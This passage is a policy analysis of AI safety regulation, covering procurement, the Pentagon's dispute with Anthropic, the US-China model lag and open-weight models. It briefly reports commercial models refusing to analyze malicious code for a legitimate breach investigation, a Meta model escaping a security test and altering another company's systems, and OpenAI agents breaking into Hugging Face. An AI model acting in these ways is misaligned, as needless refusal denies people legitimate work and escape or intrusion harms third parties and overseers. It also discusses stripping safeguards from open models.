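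The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has since written its own contract clause. During the consultation, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the unbiased AI principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA adopted some of the public's comments and issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause starts on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

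Vague requirements weaken any reward for meeting them. A developer can budget for a named test with a passing score, but it can't easily estimate what "ideological neutrality" will cost or whether the next official will agree that it has complied. A requirement for "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI would have the same problem.

Under a process that began with a 2023 executive order, California asks bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer the state. Britain's Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, lets public bodies choose the most advantageous bid instead of the cheapest. The EU has voluntary model clauses for AI contracts, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. British and EU law both require the criteria for choosing a bid to relate to the subject of the contract. A public body can therefore score the safety of the model it is buying,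 but would struggle to reward a company's wider safety research.

### How much governments buy

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each over two years. Each is worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. That is well below the 4 percent break-even share in the earlier example. OpenAI and Anthropic even offered their models to federal agencies for $1 in 2025, presumably in the hope of later sales.

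Direct sales of language models to governments look too small to pay for safety across a frontier developer's whole business. Although the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI for the 2026 fiscal year, about $9.4 billion of that was for aerial drones.

The government also has indirect influence, because thousands of companies sell to it and many of them use AI models in their work. A condition on those contractors can affect far more revenue than a condition on the government's own purchases.

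### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Government purchasing can also punish a developer for restricting how its model is used. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version with fewer usage restrictions than the commercial model. Its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Defense Department used the model.

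In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. This rule also applied to every supplier, but it required them to give up restrictions rather than add safeguards.

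Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at about the same time.

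The department argues that elected officials and military commanders, not suppliers, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a conflict. Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

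Anthropic replied that its testing showed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government acted under two different laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results.

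| Government action | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain designation under a defense procurement law | District court struck it down on August 27 |
| Order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic | District court struck it down on August 27 |
| Ban on Anthropic across federal agencies | District court blocked agencies from enforcing it |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Appeals court upheld it on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

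In the first case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The official justification was a four-page memorandum, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or shut down a model once the department had it. Lin also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

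A panel of the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the second case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent authorized uses (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters (2026), *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

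The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

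Even if Anthropic wins completely, the government will still be free to buy elsewhere. Under Lin's order, the department may choose any AI vendor, and the restrictions alone may be reason enough not to choose Anthropic. The courts are deciding only what the government may do beyond declining to buy from Anthropic.

That question involves far more money than the contract did. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could have earned in a year from the $200 million agreement. Most of the threatened loss was business with contractors and other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. An early court injunction limited the damage,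 so the estimate is of revenue at risk rather than actual losses.

The two prohibited uses are unusual, and someone could support the department and still want strict tests for bioweapons or hacking. But other developers will have noticed that a company that restricts how its product is used can lose much more than the sale it refuses.

### Rewards that a new government can withdraw

Purchasing policy changes quickly. The Biden administration issued a memorandum on responsible AI purchasing in autumn 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it about six months later. Anthropic went from its $200 million award to a government-wide ban in seven months.

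Before investing, developers have to account for the chance that a program will end. Suppose qualifying costs $300 million up front and then brings in $100 million of profit a year. If the program has a 25 percent chance of ending after each year, it lasts four years on average, and the developer expects to gain $100 million overall. If the chance is 50 percent, it lasts two years on average, and the developer expects to lose $100 million.

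A reward written into a statute is harder to withdraw, because Congress has to vote to change it. The orphan drug credit has survived since 1983, although Congress halved its rate in 2017. A safety tax credit or Ball's legal protection could also last, while a preference that exists only in a purchasing memorandum may end before a developer has recovered its costs.

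## The remaining disadvantage against Chinese developers

The disadvantage a domestic mandate creates for American developers against Chinese rivals depends largely on how far ahead the Americans are, because a subsidy can't replace lost time. A developer with a nine-month lead can spend two months on testing and stay ahead, while one with a seven-week lead could fall behind.

### Measuring the lead in months

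Researchers usually measure how many months a Chinese model lags by finding the first American model that matched its test score and counting the time between the two dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

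The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since, because no better open-weight model has come out. Moonshot had already started selling access to the model on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Fable 5.1 appeared. Customers don't need the weights to switch suppliers, so 52 days is the better measure of the commercial lead at its narrowest.

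The lag is longer on tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI combines many cybersecurity tests into an index, on which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That score falls between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), though some models' scores come from only a few tests.

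In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on two kinds of task. On 70 short exercises, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this task as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

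Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution).

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, with Willison's launch date | General ability, on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale | 52 days |
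| Raschka | General ability, on December 3 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Wang's overall judgment | 6 to 9 months |

Some of the spread reflects real differences between abilities, and some reflects the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for questions that anyone can download. Impressions of a single model also differ. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 could match models like Claude Opus 4.8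 at working as an agent, but the US government's testing center, CAISI, found it less capable than Opus 4.8 at hacking.

All of these estimates except Wang's compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. For now, they can stand in for a comparison of the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese. However, they cover only publicly available models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

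### A two-month test and a slower pace

Suppose a law requires a two-month test before each release, and a developer had planned to launch models in January, July and the following January. The models now come out in March, September and the following March. Each is two months late, but the delay doesn't accumulate, because the developer can work on the next model while evaluators test the current one.

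A rule that makes research 10 percent slower works differently. After ten months the developer has done nine months' work and is one month behind its old schedule. After twenty months it is two months behind. If Chinese rivals keep advancing at the pace the Americans kept before the rule, the lead after $t$ months is

$$L(t) = L_0 - d - st$$

where $L_0$ is the lead at the start, $d$ is the delay from testing and $s$ is the fraction by which research slows.

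| Lead at the start | Lead after a two-month test | Time until a 10% slower pace uses up the lead | Time until both together use it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (52 days) | 0.3 months behind | 17 months | Behind from the first release |
| 3 months | 1 month | 30 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 40 months | 20 months |
| 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 65 months | 45 months |
| 9 months | 7 months | 90 months | 70 months |

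If the lead is three months, the test uses up two months immediately but leaves the last month intact. The slower pace shortens the lead by little more than a month in the first year but eliminates it in two and a half years. A legislature that wants to protect the lead should therefore worry more about rules that slow research than about a fixed test, unless the lead is as short as the 52-day estimate.

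These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because developers already test their models. If a company would have spent a month on testing anyway, a rule requiring two months of testing adds one month.

The delay from a waiting period can accumulate if the waiting period restricts research, as Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and makes research a third faster than the previous model did. Waiting two months before using each new model would slow research by about 8 percent, nearly as much as the 10 percent in the table.

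The lead is also limited to a few companies. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on Raschka's chart, below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A two-month test would put Ergo further behind.

### Why a large lead in chips gives a small lead in models

American companies have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. One of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger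 data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead of years that a seven-to-one advantage in chips might suggest. Parekh attributes this to Chinese companies' use of three American resources: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models, which the companies use for distillation. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese companies' remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is almost three times the number of H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024.

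Knowledge also spreads without anyone breaking a rule. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri points to published research, staff who change jobs and rapid gains in efficiency. The cost of running a model fell from 20 dollars to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. A company a few months behind can therefore often reach the leader's level for less than the leader spent.

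If Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation after release, delaying those releases also delays the Chinese. Suppose half of Chinese progress depends on access to new American models. A two-month test would then hold the Chinese back by a month, and the American lead would shrink by one month instead of two. There seems to be no good public estimate of the true share.

In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against all three sources that Parekh describes. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. By the formula, a nine-month lag would leave room for the two-month test and almost six years of slower research, if the restrictions hold.

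State support favors China, most visibly in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap. But cheap power is of limited use to a company that can't get enough chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. Private investment, by contrast, heavily favors the United States. Abiri puts private AI investment in 2024 at 109 billion dollars in the United States and 9.3 billion in China.

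Chinese subsidies let a Chinese company charge less, which leaves an American company less room to pass its safety costs on to customers. Repealing an American safety rule wouldn't remove this effect, because the subsidies aren't a safety cost.

### Prices and customers

Some Chinese models are already so much cheaper that the cost of American safety work makes little difference. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. If a new safety rule added 10 percent to the American price, Opus 4.6 would go from 2.5 times the price of GLM-5.2 to 2.7 times. A customer who mainly wants a low price has probably switched already.

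The top Chinese models, though, are priced much closer to American ones. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. When two models have the same price, a safety cost of 10 percent could determine which one a customer buys.

There is little evidence on how many people use Chinese models. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a RAND study in which Chinese models' global market share rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The largest gains were in developing countries. The figure is almost two years old and doesn't show whether the new users stayed.

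An American mandate would have little effect on American developers' sales in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so they can't lose customers there to Chinese rivals. American and Chinese developers compete mostly for customers in the United States and in third countries.

### The rules Chinese developers face

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Before offering a model to the Chinese public, a company has to complete a security assessment and a review of the model's content. According to Abiri, Baidu waited about six months for ERNIE Bot's assessment. That is three times as long as the hypothetical American test. Once the authorities had standardized the paperwork, most leading models cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

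Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and later revised, addresses dangers such as misuse and loss of control but is voluntary.

Chinese developers therefore do pay for compliance, though mostly for a different kind of safety. The mandatory reviews focus heavily on political and social content, and they apply to services for the public in China. A model that never criticizes the government may still help someone write malware. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous hacking and biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but usually complied after a few more attempts.

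Chinese developers have shown some signs of more caution. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work. The company had also signed the international safety commitments that governments and developers agreed to in Seoul in 2024. With a delay like this, Z.ai loses some of the time that an American company would lose to a mandatory test.

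In the formula for the competitive penalty, the Chinese rival's safety cost $c_j$ is therefore above zero. But that cost still looks much smaller than a careful American developer's when it comes to the catastrophic risks that American laws address. China's content rules reduce its companies' overall advantage without making their models harder to misuse.

### Whether regulation hands the market to China

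ITIF argues that foreign regulation, chiefly the EU's, weakens American companies and creates an opening for Chinese competitors. Opponents of American mandates make much the same argument. It depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

One premise is that rules are expensive enough to matter. ITIF's leading example is Meta, which spent 590,000 engineering hours on the EU's Digital Markets Act, equivalent to 355 engineers working for a year. At $500,000 per engineer, that would be about $178 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue. The Act is also a competition law that includes no safety tests. ITIF also reports that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of the same law. This example is more relevant because a delay reduces a developer's lead over Chinese competitors.

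Abiri replies that good regulation can make companies faster. After American drug companies began paying fees to fund reviews, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. The example supports giving an AI regulator enough staff and a fixed deadline, but even 9.9 months is longer than any estimate of the American lead in the first table. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be very costly, citing American banking reform after the financial crisis.

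ITIF also says that Chinese companies face "no comparable burden at home". That is fair for tests of dangerous capabilities, but Baidu's six-month wait shows that it is wrong for regulation in general.

The argument also assumes that the customers American companies lose will go to Chinese ones. The RAND figures aren't evidence of this, because Chinese models gained their share in early 2025, before California's law or the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied. Low prices and free weights are more likely explanations. Still, a uniform mandate could raise the risk of losing customers to Chinese companies. If only Anthropic delays a model, its customers can turn to OpenAI or Google, but if all three have to delay, a Chinese model may be the best new one on sale.

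The case against regulation also assumes that moving fast produces a lasting lead. Abiri thinks this is false, because the best American model's advantage in one public ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The choice of dates helps this argument, since *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists both). Abiri concludes that a few months' advantage isn't worth giving up safety for, but an opponent can answer that a country only a few months ahead can't give up any of that time.

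Those who want to race expect the first country with very advanced AI to gain advantages that compound until nobody can catch up. Abiri instead expects rivals to acquire the same dangerous capabilities within months, so that racing leaves everyone exposed. If AI soon speeds up AI research dramatically, a three-month lead could become decisive. A two-month test would then be a much greater disadvantage than today's sales suggest, but skipping it would also be much more dangerous.

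In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) accepts that the lead matters but argues that the United States can slow down and still keep it. In Parrack's view, the real American advantage is a nine-to-one lead over China in computing power. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. A 10 percent slowdown would reduce that to 1.7 times, so the American company would still pull ahead.

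The average Chinese lag measured by Epoch AI grew by one month between October 2025 and May 2026. It would have grown by more than three if American research were 1.9 times as fast and nothing reached Chinese companies from American ones. Parrack acknowledges that the lead is "functionally illusory" if rivals can copy or steal most of it, and would use some of the time gained by slowing down to improve security.

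Parrack's other arguments don't depend on research speed. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. The United States could also run far more copies of its models. If each country used computing power equal to half of China's total for research, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else.

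China could weaken the case by pooling its chips. The 1.9 figure is close to the square root of 3.5, so this estimate assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If three equal Chinese companies combined their machines, the American company's advantage in computing power would fall from 3.5 to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only 8 percent faster. A 10 percent slowdown would then put the American company slightly behind.

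### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The November restrictions on chips and distillation should help show how much Chinese companies relied on American resources. If the Chinese lag grows from today's three months toward nine during 2027, they relied on those resources heavily, and the United States would have time for more testing than the current lag suggests. If the lag stays near three months, a two-month test would use up most of the American lead, and critics of a domestic mandate would have a much stronger case.

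Sales data could show where customers go when an American model is late or unavailable. Anthropic's two best models were off the market for 19 days in June 2026, and cloud companies that sell both American and Chinese models probably know which ones their customers used instead. Their data would show how much business a single company loses and to whom. To predict the effect of a uniform mandate, researchers would also need data from a period when several American companies were late at once.

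Comparing the lag before and after a new law would also help, though the laws in force require too little to provide a good test. The lag grew slightly after California's law took effect in January 2026, but that law mostly requires documents and was never likely to shrink it. Developers could provide better evidence now by publishing the dates on which they finished training each model, finished testing it and put it on sale. Those dates would show how much delay a two-month test would add.

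## Open-weight models as a way around the rules

Most safety duties assume that one company controls a model and can change, monitor or withdraw it when a regulator asks, but no company has that control once the model's weights are public. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but a mandate would be about as hard to apply to them if an American company had published them.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

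Suppose a developer tests a model, meets every legal duty and publishes the weights. Within days, 10,000 people have copies, and a researcher discovers that the model can help with serious cyberattacks. If the model were closed, the developer could block the dangerous requests within hours. Because the weights are public, the developer can delete the upload and publish a safer version, but the 10,000 copies still work as before.

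A legal recall has the same limit, because an order to the developer doesn't delete anyone else's copy. The European Commission could start ordering recalls on August 2, 2026, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies that support open models, concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

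Many companies can also sell access to the same open model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives examples including Amazon, Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. If one host pays to screen requests and another doesn't, the second can sell the same model for less. Hosts that screen requests then face the competitive penalty that a mandate removed for developers.

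A closed model's developer can look for patterns of misuse across all its customers, but each host of an open model sees only its own customers, and nobody monitors use on private machines. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) acknowledges that users can also remove an open model's built-in safeguards, in some cases within minutes.

### Three routes and the laws that reach them

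A customer who switches to a cheaper open model breaks no rule, because the duties described so far fall on the developer. Whether that developer has paid for safety depends on which law applies to it. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the EU market. The developer that uploads the model is responsible, even if it is based outside the EU, and the website that stores the model is not. If the developer has clearly excluded European use, a business that builds the model into a product sold in the EU takes on the developer's duties instead.

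A developer might also publish weights to avoid duties tied to running a service. European law offers it little. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a free and open-source license can exempt a developer from three duties:

- keeping technical documentation for regulators
- giving documentation to companies that build on the model
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

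An open-weight developer that qualifies for the EU's exemptions must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. None of the exemptions applies to models with systemic risk, so a developer whose model is above the EU's compute threshold normally gains no exemption by publishing the weights. The developer also cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by promising good safeguards, because the Commission's guidelines treat safeguards as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that it is absent.

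The exemption also requires the developer to give the model away. LexBlog notes that the license may include reasonable security measures such as verifying users. But the license must let those users redistribute the model, so the developer can't verify everyone who gets a copy.

California, New York and Illinois define a large developer by compute and revenue, regardless of how it releases its models. Publishing weights therefore doesn't exempt a developer, but it makes compliance cheaper. For example, California requires a developer to explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, and a published model has no unreleased weights to secure. A developer that doesn't host the model as a service also has no user requests to screen.

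The federal government's voluntary review gives open models a much larger advantage. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covered only closed models. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to store its model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy. Nine days after the Axios report, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described preparations to bring powerful open models into the review. The White House has kept the framework secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether it made the change.

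The exemption had a precedent in a 2025 export rule. That rule restricted where companies could send the weights of powerful closed models but exempted open ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Exports of open weights are hard to control because anyone can download them.

Few companies would publish a model just to avoid a 30-day review. Suppose a closed model would earn $100 million a month in profit for a year. The review would cost its developer about $100 million. Publishing the weights would avoid that cost, but competing hosts would then drive down the price and wipe out most of the year's $1.2 billion profit. The exemption matters more to a company that earns its money elsewhere, for example from advertising or chips. It also gives every open developer a month's advantage over closed rivals that take part in the review.

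MacCarthy objects to the exemption by citing Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would have needed no federal review under the August framework. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so identical checks would create paperwork without equal protection. Those differences would justify designing a different test for open models rather than exempting them.

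The third route begins with a model that complied when its developer released it. Someone else then changes it. Under the European guidelines, that person or company takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta reports $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model, a little above the rule-of-thumb estimate, so the line for that model is

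$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3.8 \times 10^{25} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25}$$

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The Commission admits that few modifications reach these levels today. It calls the one-third rule indicative and says the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing safeguards has such an effect however little compute it takes, but a company reading the FAQ would conclude that it has no duties below the threshold. California's compute test leaves a similar gap.

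| Route | EU law | State laws | Federal review, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer switches to an open model | Duties stay with the developer | Duties stay with the developer, if the law covers it | Open models exempt |
| Developer publishes weights | Exempt from three duties, but only without systemic risk | No exemption | Open models exempt |
| Third party changes the model | Duties above a third of the original compute | Usually none | Open models exempt |

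### Why customers switch

Price seems to be the main reason for choosing open-weight models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* reports that businesses with high AI bills are looking more at open models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of their cost. The saving was smaller in AISI's tests, where GLM-5.2 cost 40 percent as much per completed task as Claude Opus 4.6. Safety costs account for little of either gap. The Manhattan Institute attributes the low prices to competition among hosts, which pushes prices toward the cost of computing.

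Estimates of actual use vary with the customers they cover. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. OpenRouter is a marketplace for developers who want to compare and swap models, so its figures probably overstate switching, and they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open models had 11 percent of business use in late 2025, down from 19 percent a year earlier. That estimate predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and the share may have risen since. Download counts don't measure use, because a company can download a model once and use it many times or not at all.

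Other customers want control. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company, and a manufacturer can train one on its own designs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data and regulated work among the legitimate reasons for using open models. Running its own copy also protects a business from losing access to a model. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later and cited the withdrawal as evidence that American models were unreliable. The Next Web reports that Z.ai's shares rose 33 percent.

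Some customers want fewer safeguards, sometimes for good reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code. It then used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, says that some providers offer special access to people studying defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

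Only these customers leave because of the safeguards themselves. A closed developer could win some of them back by verifying who they are and relaxing its restrictions for legitimate security work, but it would have to publish a model's weights to win back customers who need to run the model on their own machines.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture, since closed developers benefit when their open rivals face more scrutiny.

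The open letter followed two days later. Techdirt (2026) credits Nvidia with organizing it, *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft, and Fortune (2026) describes a coalition led by both. By August it had 235 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, which signed after publication. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run these models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell computing time.

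The letter argues that open models keep prices down, let customers avoid depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as capable as those attackers use. It also says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It asks the government to expand access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". It defends distillation as an ordinary technique but accepts that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

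Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a statement three days later, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not improve safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asks for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

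Amodei also doubts that wide access favors defenders. He worries, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions, and says that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

Techdirt replied that Anthropic opposes banning open models but wants to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. Techdirt objects mainly to the action against distillation. It argues that if tests can find dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, stopping distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. It is less critical of testing, but warns that a legal requirement to test could become an exercise that only the largest companies can afford.

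Techdirt is right that distillation and safety are separate questions. A crackdown on distillation would protect a developer's investment whether the developer was careful or careless. The objection to testing is weaker, because the exemption for less capable models would spare most small companies.

A stronger version of the objection is that the same rule can affect open and closed models differently. Suppose a closed model and an open one have the same dangerous hacking ability, and both refuse to use it. If the examiner tests them as released, both pass, though users may later remove the open model's refusals. If the examiner tests the open model without its safeguards, the open model fails, while the closed model can pass because its developer still screens every request. The second test is more realistic, but it amounts to a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain level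 of danger, even though the rule's wording is the same for everyone.

Such a test doesn't have to stop every release. In 2025, before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the altered model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. The company went ahead with the release. OpenAI was judging its own product, so a mandatory version of the test would need an outside examiner.

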